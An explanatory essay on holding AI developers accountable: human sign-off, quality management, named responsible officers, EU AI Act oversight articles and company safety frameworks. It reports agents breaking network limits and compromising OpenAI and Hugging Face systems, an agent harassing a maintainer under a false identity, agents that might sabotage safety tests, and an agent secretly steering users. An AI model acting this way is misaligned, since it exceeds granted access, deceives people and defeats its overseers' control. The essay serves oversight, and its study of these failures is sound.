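# Accountability inside AI developers: human sign-off, quality management and named responsible people

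## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

An AI developer is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. This conduct includes training a very large model, releasing it, and letting AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) do the company's own research. Laws and company policies that try to make developers accountable often use three methods. The first is to require a person to approve critical decisions, meaning those whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. The second is to require a quality management system, which is a documented way for the company to make its products meet requirements and to correct itself when they do not. The third is a legal requirement that the company name someone who is formally responsible for compliance.

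### An actor and a forum

Writers on AI have mostly taken their definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had in mind public bodies, which answer to parliaments, courts, audit offices and journalists. For an AI company, the forum might be its board, a regulator or a judge.

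Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, questioning and judgement are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information, but a satisfied forum need not punish anyone. The word "consequences" is deliberately broad. Many ombudsmen secure redress even though they cannot formally sanction anyone, and an audit office usually exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. The power to veto a decision also counts as a consequence.

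The duty to explain, taken alone, is called answerability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word only for the first step, giving reasons, while *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses it for the whole relation, including consequences. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing AI companies, since much of what they offer the public is only explanation, and some of it is less than that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that leading developers' disclosures of how far they have delegated research to AI agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each developer uses its own metrics. Bovens would call this transparency. A forum can use the information a company discloses but cannot demand what the company leaves out.

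In everyday speech, "accountable" is also a word of praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by Bovens, separates this virtue from the mechanism of having to answer to someone. A conscientious company may have the virtue without answering to anyone, but the mechanism has to work on companies that lack the virtue.

### Whom the laws name

Laws differ in which actor they hold accountable. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under their own name, even free of charge. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under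 its own authority. The definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes personal, non-professional use. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and a bank that uses the software is a deployer.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". The phrase usually means the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the statute defines them by computing power. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and adds duties for "large" frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

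An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as a light-touch measure that uses transparency to secure safety and accountability. Transparency alone would not meet Bovens's test, but the law also carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer's failure to follow its own published framework counts as a violation. For a company over the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The possibility of a fine satisfies Bovens's definition, though a single fine of that size seems unlikely to change a release date.

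Neither law treats the AI system as the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that people often cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, because no party in them is able to answer. In one of their cases, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. They argue that only a change in the arrangement could have provided someone to hold accountable.

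### What outsiders cannot see, and whom they cannot find

A company at least has people who can be questioned. Two older problems from organisation theory help explain why questioning them so often fails.

Economists and political scientists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts on behalf of another, knows things the other cannot easily observe, and may want something different. The agent here is a person or organisation, not software. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of such relations around AI. The public depends on its government, the government on AI companies, a company's board on its executives, and customers on whoever built the product. At each link, the party that knows more may also have the stronger reason to go ahead.

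Outsiders who try to close the gap depend on the company for information. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment to date, redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Insiders can also lack information. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another AI firm, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If the board had asked about it in June, it might well have been given a wrong answer in good faith.

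When many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" among public officials, and it also makes it hard to say who should answer for an AI release. One group filters the training data, another chooses the safety tests, and somebody else classes an incident as minor. These choices may have made the release inevitable before anyone proposes it. People also move to other jobs before the results of their choices are known. Bovens writes of organisations whose conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

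Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects two easy ways to assign blame. If the forum blames only the organisation, all its members are equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did. If the leader "takes responsibility", the leader often suffers little and the search for others responsible tends to stop. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because each of those other people could use it too, leaving nobody responsible.

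Thompson's own remedy starts by describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to find the person who caused an oil spill, but possible to find those who skipped the usual precautions on the well. The organisation should also name overseers in advance to monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that job. Thompson concedes that the harm often exceeds what individuals could fairly be blamed for, even together. Overseers also face a principal-agent problem of their own, because they need to be independent but usually have to depend on people inside the company to learn how it really works.

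### Three devices

Sign-off is a recorded approval by an identified person, without which a decision may not take effect. It is the only one of the three devices that requires a person to judge a particular proposal before it is carried out. It also makes that person responsible for an outcome that might otherwise have come about through a series of small steps. Strictly speaking, the power to block a proposal is control, and accountability comes afterwards, when someone asks how the approver used that power. The two work together because a person who expects questions tends to decide more carefully. The weakness of sign-off is that approvers know mostly what is in the file they are given, which usually comes from people who want the approval.

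A quality management system covers the work between sign-offs, from design through to use. It is especially useful for faults that did not result from anyone's decision. When a test fails, a procedure requires somebody to record the failure, find the cause and test again, whether or not an executive is paying attention. The EU AI Act requires such a system from providers of high-risk AI systems, which it regulates most strictly because of how they are used, for example in hiring. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It pairs each warning level for a model's dangerous abilities with a required level of protection, and a company that cannot reach that protection must pause development until it can. However, procedures work badly in cases their writers did not foresee, and a hearing needs a person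 to question.

Naming a responsible person gives outsiders someone to summon. That person may be a compliance officer, responsible for ensuring that the organisation obeys a law, or an authorised representative, a person or firm inside a jurisdiction who deals with its regulators for a developer based abroad. Campos and colleagues also propose a "risk owner" personally responsible for managing each particular risk. These duties continue between decisions, when there is nothing to sign, and the holder cannot easily reply that the matter belonged to another department. But the named person may not have made the decision. A compliance officer may have had no power to stop a release, and a representative abroad may have learned of it only after it was public. The decision owner is the person who has authority over the decision and must answer for it afterwards. If a law names only someone else,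 the regulator gets its explanation from a person who did not make the decision.

### Two meanings of human oversight

The "human oversight" that AI policies often promise can mean two things. A person may supervise what an AI system produces, as when a recruiter checks a ranking of candidates or an engineer reads code that an agent wrote. Or a person may decide whether the developer should release the system, use it inside the company, or loosen its monitoring. The AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems concerns supervision of the system in use, whereas sign-off applies to the developer's own critical decisions.

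The distinction matters more as companies hand work to agents, because human review of that work is declining faster than human control over major decisions. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity at leading companies reaches a human safety reviewer, while people still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found the same split on a much smaller scale. The project's operator let agents write the software and do much of the technical review, but kept control of what entered production. She did not have to follow every line of code, but she had to know what each reviewing mechanism had observed and what conclusions its output could support.

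That second condition is harder to meet. A director who approves a release based on a summary written by AI reviewers has kept the authority to decide, but perhaps not much else. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat authority as only one requirement of what they call institutional control. Identifiable people also need information, independence and enough time to use them. Somebody must also be able to monitor and stop the system in practice, which an organisation chart cannot guarantee.

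### One release, from failed test to inquiry

Suppose Halden, an invented developer, plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its rules permit release only if the model complies with at most 2 of 100 test requests for help with a cyberattack. The model complies with 7. The tester enters the result in a log that nobody can alter, and under Halden's quality procedure the entry suspends the release date and gives an engineer ten days to find the cause. The engineer finds that the safety training worked well in English but poorly in other languages. After further training, a second team repeats the test with new requests, and the model complies with 3, which is still above the limit.

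The decision goes to Mara Lind, who owns release decisions under Halden's rules. The head of product argues that 3 is as good as 2, but Lind refuses. Three weeks later the figure is down to 1, but the tester who logged the original failure objects that a hundred requests are too few, because with one failure in a hundred the true rate could still be around 5 per cent. Lind signs off on the release after replying in writing that she accepts the uncertainty, because Halden will run the model only on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary.

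Eight months later, criminals use the model to attack a hospital. Halden sells the model in Europe under its own name, so it is a provider there, and if the training took more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer in California. A regulator calls Lind in and asks why she approved the release. Thompson's advice about narrow descriptions applies here. Although Lind did not carry out the attack or write the tests, she can be asked to defend releasing the model on the evidence of a hundred requests after a colleague had warned her that they were too few.

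Lind can show the regulator the failed test, the correction, her earlier refusal, the warning and her reply to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the regulator judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. Lind probably meets that standard, though a regulator might still find her reply inadequate. (Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they acknowledge that theory doesn't show that their measures will work.) If the regulator can only listen, Lind has been answerable, but holding Halden accountable for the release requires the power to fine it, order larger tests or take the model off the market.

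## Which decisions should need a human signature, and what must the signature contain?

In the Halden example, only the release needed a signature. The company had already made other decisions that could have done as much harm, such as starting the training run and letting staff or agents use the unfinished model. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions the leading developers have committed to keep in human hands. Anthropic, for example, is considering requiring human approval for some decisions as agents take over more of its research, but it has not yet said which ones.

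### The candidates

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers draw up a common list of decisions that need a human signature, and they offer a first version. Several entries concern developing more capable models: approving a costly pre-training run (the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data), scaling up experiments, and choosing a checkpoint to build on. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If it has a hidden fault, every model the company develops from it may have the same fault.

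The list would also require a company to get human approval before it deploys a model, internally or to the public, or weakens its oversight of AI agents. Weakening oversight is easy to overlook. A classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI includes deciding which experiment to run next and what to ship to the main model, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Relaxing it may not even look like a decision, because people who use the automated filters that block agents' risky actions can change what the filters block and add exceptions. An engineer might therefore remove a safeguard by editing a setting.

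The remaining entries are delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment, and retiring or replacing models. Retirement could matter if, for instance, the old model was monitoring the company's agents. Requiring a senior signature to stop a training run, however, would make the company less safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. A sensible rule for AI developers would let many people stop the work and require a signature to restart it.

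### Why a signature at release comes too late

A developer can use a model for months before the public sees it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the first real incidents in which developers partly lost control of their agents came in 2026, involved all the leading companies, and all began in internal deployment. A rule about public release does not cover the conditions under which a company runs its own agents.

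Earlier decisions can also weaken the evidence for the release decision. Agents inside these companies write most of the research code and help to produce and analyse safety tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an agent with unintended goals could influence the next model's training or sabotage its tests. The person approving the release would then be reading results that the faulty agent helped to produce, and might have no way of telling.

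A signature at release also comes late, when the company has already spent the money, told its customers and perhaps announced a date. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want companies to record the earlier ones too. Release still needs its own signature, especially if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them.

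### Taking away one condition at a time

A signature is useful only if the signer could have refused. The Halden example shows why Rosenbacke and colleagues require the signer to have information, authority, independence and time. Mara Lind refused the release when the model complied with 3 of 100 test requests, and approved it once the figure had fallen to 1.

Suppose Lind's file had contained the last test result but not the two failures before it, nor the tester's warning that a hundred requests were too few. She would have approved the release in good faith, and her signature would have looked the same as an informed one. An approver therefore needs the original results and a chance to question the people who produced them, as well as a summary.

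If the signer lacks the authority to stop a release, the head of product can release the model despite her refusal, and her signature is only advice. She may also pay less attention. In an experiment on moral responsibility in drone supervision, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash.

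Lind is not independent if the head of product decides her bonus, even if she can read everything and block anything. Full independence is hard to arrange for a decision owner, who is usually an executive with a stake in the company's success. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead require it of the challenger, the person who argues against a proposal before the decision. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the proposal going through. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts.

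Finally, suppose that the file reaches Lind an hour before the launch. She can refuse to sign, but she has no chance to find a reason to. Finding one can take months, as it did when OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic. If a decision is irreversible, the check has to finish before the company acts, so the company cannot let the launch date determine how long the check takes.

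The paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists slightly different requirements for an overseer, namely causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two roughly match authority and information. Fitting intentions are an addition that organisational structure cannot supply, and an overseer who is unwilling to make the effort will fail even with every other advantage. Independence protects a conscientious approver from pressure, but it does not create that willingness.

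### What the record should contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision leave a written record with five parts: the source of the evidence, any objection raised in advance and who raised it, the name of the decision owner, whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and the outcome. The company must complete the first four before anyone acts on the decision, and add the outcome later. An objection recorded after the decision shows only that the company heard it when it was too late to change anything.

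Halden's record for its release might look like this, with invented names and dates.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Petra Nowak, safety tester, 16 March: the model complied with 7 of 100 requests. Sam Aldous, second test team: 3 of 100 on 8 April and 1 of 100 on 29 April. Halden's limit is 2. |
| Challenge | Petra Nowak, 30 April: a hundred requests are too few, and the true rate could be around 5 per cent. |
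| Decision | Mara Lind, 4 May: approved, overriding the challenge. Reason: Halden will run the model only on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. |
| Stopping and undoing | Halden can switch off access to the model. Nobody has rehearsed this. Halden cannot take back answers that users have already received. |
| What followed | January: criminals used the model to attack a hospital. Halden opened a review of the decision. |

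The fourth entry shows a weakness in the third. Lind accepted the uncertainty because Halden could withdraw the model, but nobody had checked how long that would take or whether the monitoring would detect an attack in time. If she had seen the fourth entry before signing, she could have asked for a rehearsal. Helping signers find such gaps beforehand seems a better reason to keep the record than using it after a disaster.

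Under the proposal, an independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary with the decision owner's name, whether anyone challenged the decision, and what happened. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without being penalized. No such supervisor exists yet, and until one does, a company could quietly leave out an awkward challenge.

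Rosenbacke and colleagues also have four tests for a company's public claims about who is in control. The company must name a person with defined authority over the decision, since a committee or job title is not enough. It must give the date the arrangement took or will take effect. It must give a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged or how long the checks took. And it must describe a stop that it has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or admit that it has done neither.

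Halden would pass the first test by naming Lind, whereas the statement "We take release decisions very seriously" would fail all four. The choice of number also matters, because many stops could mean a vigilant supervisor or careless earlier work. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A company could still manipulate this figure by submitting weak proposals and then "improving" them.

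### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set the rules for supervising high-risk systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

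The provider must then supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. A recruiter might notice that the software has started to rank everyone with a career break near the bottom.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
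3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might measure similarity to people the company hired before, and not an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A warning in a manual is unlikely to remove this bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the requirement into more practical questions, such as whether the software offers several alternatives instead of one prediction, and whether more than one person oversees each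 case.

An Article 14 overseer must be able to intervene but need not approve each decision (*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, 2026). The software's ranking stands if the recruiter does nothing, whereas the model stays unreleased unless Lind acts. The paper argues that well-designed oversight of the first kind may protect people better than requiring a human in every decision, because a human can be present without having much effect.

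Article 14 requires something close to a sign-off for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify those who confirmed the match. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most damage.

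Article 26 covers deployers. A bank that uses the hiring software must assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, which they must request in advance or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a suspect from objective facts is exempt.

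Of the four conditions for a useful signature, the two articles cover information and authority best. Neither mentions independence. Time might count as part of "necessary support", but a recruiter who has two minutes for each applicant and whose manager dislikes overrides could have all the formal powers in the list and seldom use them.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI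 Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

### Decisions the two articles do not reach

Even in 2028, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require anyone at a developer to sign for the training or release of a model. Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for people to supervise a high-risk system in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint those supervisors. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A decision to begin a large training run therefore falls outside the Act's oversight rules, however dangerous the resulting model might be.

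Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. In favour of coverage, the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, and European Commission guidelines treat use in internal processes as one way of placing a general-purpose model on the market. But Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo would not extend this exclusion to research aimed at products, though the boundary between scientific and product research is blurred.

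Even if Pistillo's reading prevailed, Article 14 would not cover most internal use, because the article applies only to high-risk systems and Annex III does not include AI research. A developer that used its model to rank its own job applicants in Europe would probably need human oversight under the article, but using the same model to design its successor would not trigger that requirement. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a go/no-go rule, since its signatories commit to proceeding only if they find the risks acceptable.

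### Delay and ritual

Requiring more signatures would take more time, and approval takes up a larger share of a project as agents get faster. If a project takes 20 days of work and one day for approval, approval is about 5 per cent of the total. If agents do the work ten times as fast, it is a third. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company that kept every human step would lose much of the speed it gained from using agents, while its competitors might not.

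Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges all sign for their decisions and are no slower for it. They offer no evidence, and the claim is hard to believe because pilots need time to go through a checklist and European drug makers have to wait for a qualified person to certify each batch. It would be better to admit that signatures cause delay and require them only for decisions that justify it. The 80 per cent figure comes from everyday sessions, where the agent may be waiting for an answer to a minor question, so it is mainly an argument against routine approvals. If a developer made twelve critical decisions a year and each took three days to check, the total delay would be at most 36 days, and less where other work could continue.

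Another reason to require fewer signatures is that signing can become a ritual. Organisations sometimes adopt a procedure because it makes them look responsible, and then carry on as before. An approver who signs forty proposals a day will soon stop reading them. People may follow an AI's advice even when they have time to think. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring in 86 per cent of cases. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and report how many the approvers reject.

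A short list also has a weakness, because many choices shape a release and most of them are small. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the definition of a recorded decision to include these choices. The company can do this and still ask for few signatures if it records many decisions but requires a senior signature for only a few. The engineer who chooses the safety tests would log the choice and the reason under their own name, and carry on. Lind would see the log when the release came to her. The company would also have to add related decisions together, or a manager could avoid the signature by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

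Decisions that nobody can undo may need more than one signature. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that two people approve such decisions together in advance, like the two officers who must turn separate keys to launch a nuclear missile. They count running a system that acts faster than people can respond as one of these decisions, because people may have no time to refuse once it is running.

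## Who decides at the leading AI companies, and who can overrule them?

On paper, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must jointly make the final decision to develop or deploy a model. At OpenAI, the leadership makes that decision, but the board can reverse it. The other large developers have published less about who decides, and Google DeepMind published less in its 2025 framework than in the previous one.

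Companies describe these arrangements in safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many developers promised to write one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise and six had not. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own, which gives companies a new reason to keep the wording vague.

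### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether, and why, the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

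The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves particular development and deployment decisions, checks large contracts against the policy, and receives complaints from staff who think the company has broken it. The policy does not name the officer, and it has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the chief executive's view would prevail in practice, the chief executive effectively decides alone.

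The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the two officers. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report, and the internal criticism of it, after the officers have approved it. They must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

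If the officers find that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, they need the board and the Trust to agree before going ahead on the grounds that a competitor's model could do the same. They can decide to go ahead without that agreement if they believe their safeguards will work, and inform the directors afterwards. This difference is odd, because the officers could be just as mistaken about their safeguards as about a competitor's model.

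The policy does not expressly give the board power to reverse the officers' decision. The directors could presumably still give the chief executive an order, or replace the chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the officers have already approved the report by then. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and it may make this a requirement later.

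The explanation can come even later for models that only staff and agents use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The company may have been using the model for some time by then. In its next Risk Report, it must also review whether such decisions still seem reasonable. Explaining decisions afterwards cannot prevent harm that begins during internal use.

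The board has sources of information other than the two officers. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board hears about these complaints every quarter. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it directly.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

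Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice. That advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. According to Stelling and colleagues, the leadership is also responsible for accepting any remaining risk and may decide without the group's participation.

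OpenAI's framework covers deployment more fully than training. If a model reaches the "High" level of capability, the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. It must also have adequate safeguards during development only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical".

OpenAI's board has a clearer right to intervene than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different one. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from 2025, reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee, and that OpenAI's new framework did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on decisions.

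OpenAI also made promises about this committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the company, which a nonprofit foundation controls, reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the terms in a statement of no objection. The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release that the company's rules would otherwise permit. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

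These terms matter because an attorney general could take OpenAI to court for breaking them, whereas a company can rewrite a voluntary framework on its own. But the express power to halt applies to releases, and there was no release to halt when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

A committee also needs the right information to use its power well. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups might do the work equally well, but a board member who wants to know about a dangerous ability now has to ask several teams whose main work may be something else.

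OpenAI published a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet California's requirements and those of the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, with some internal practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI has designated the newer document as its framework under California's law, so California would presumably use that one to judge a violation. A promise that appears only in the older document may therefore be harder to enforce.

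### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind used to be more open about who reviews its decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0, of September 2025, replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so an outsider who wanted to question a decision would not know which body to ask.

Version 3.0 also allows Google DeepMind to justify a deployment by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. At Anthropic, this is the argument that requires the board's approval if it plays a major part in the decision.

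Meta's February 2025 framework refers to a leadership team for these decisions. Meta clearly promises to stop development if safeguards fail, but only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique. Microsoft's 2025 framework makes designated senior executives responsible for managing risks and is subject to the company's independent internal audit. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is the vaguest of the four about how it decides whether to proceed. Under its August 2025 framework, it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are serious and unjustifiable, but it is not required to.

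### What the December 2025 study graded

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks in a study published in December 2025 and later revised. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas that counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions. The criteria came from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the researchers had helped write that framework, so the companies were compared with SaferAI's own idea of good practice.

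Each company could receive one of seven marks between 0 and 100 per cent for each criterion. A mark of 0 meant the framework did not mention the subject, and 50 meant a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something earned a higher mark than a statement that it "may". One researcher gave the first marks in three areas and another in governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

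The overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion from its competitors would have received 54. The difference between such a company and the median was greatest in governance, where copying would have earned 75 per cent and the median company earned 20. Governance is also where companies need to invent the least, because banks have long had risk officers and board risk committees.

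The table shows the marks most directly relevant to who decides. The first column of figures is the average of the next four. The last column comes from a different part of the assessment. The table also includes G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, because it had the highest mark for decision-making.

| Company | Decision-making overall | Risk owners | Management risk committee | Go/no-go protocol | Escalation of incidents | Board risk committee |
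|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 30% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 38% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 21% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 54% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Most of these companies did fairly well on rules for deciding whether to go ahead, but badly on making someone responsible for each risk. That combination is a problem for accountability. For example, a rule might require a model to pass a test before release, but if no one is responsible for the risk of cyberattacks, it may be hard to tell who should have noticed that the test was too easy.

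Anthropic scored 50 per cent for risk owners because the graders could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer takes risky decisions or advises and challenges those who take them. An officer who does both would be checking their own work.

Anthropic's 0 per cent for a management risk committee is harder to interpret, because the criterion is for a standing committee of managers and Anthropic gives the decision to two officers. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not accept a committee as a decision owner, so they would probably prefer the officers. OpenAI also received 0 per cent for this criterion, but 90 per cent for having a committee that advises management. G42's first place also deserves some caution, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

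The study graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could score well by making promises it does not keep, or badly because it is careful but publishes little. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on them.

### What has changed since

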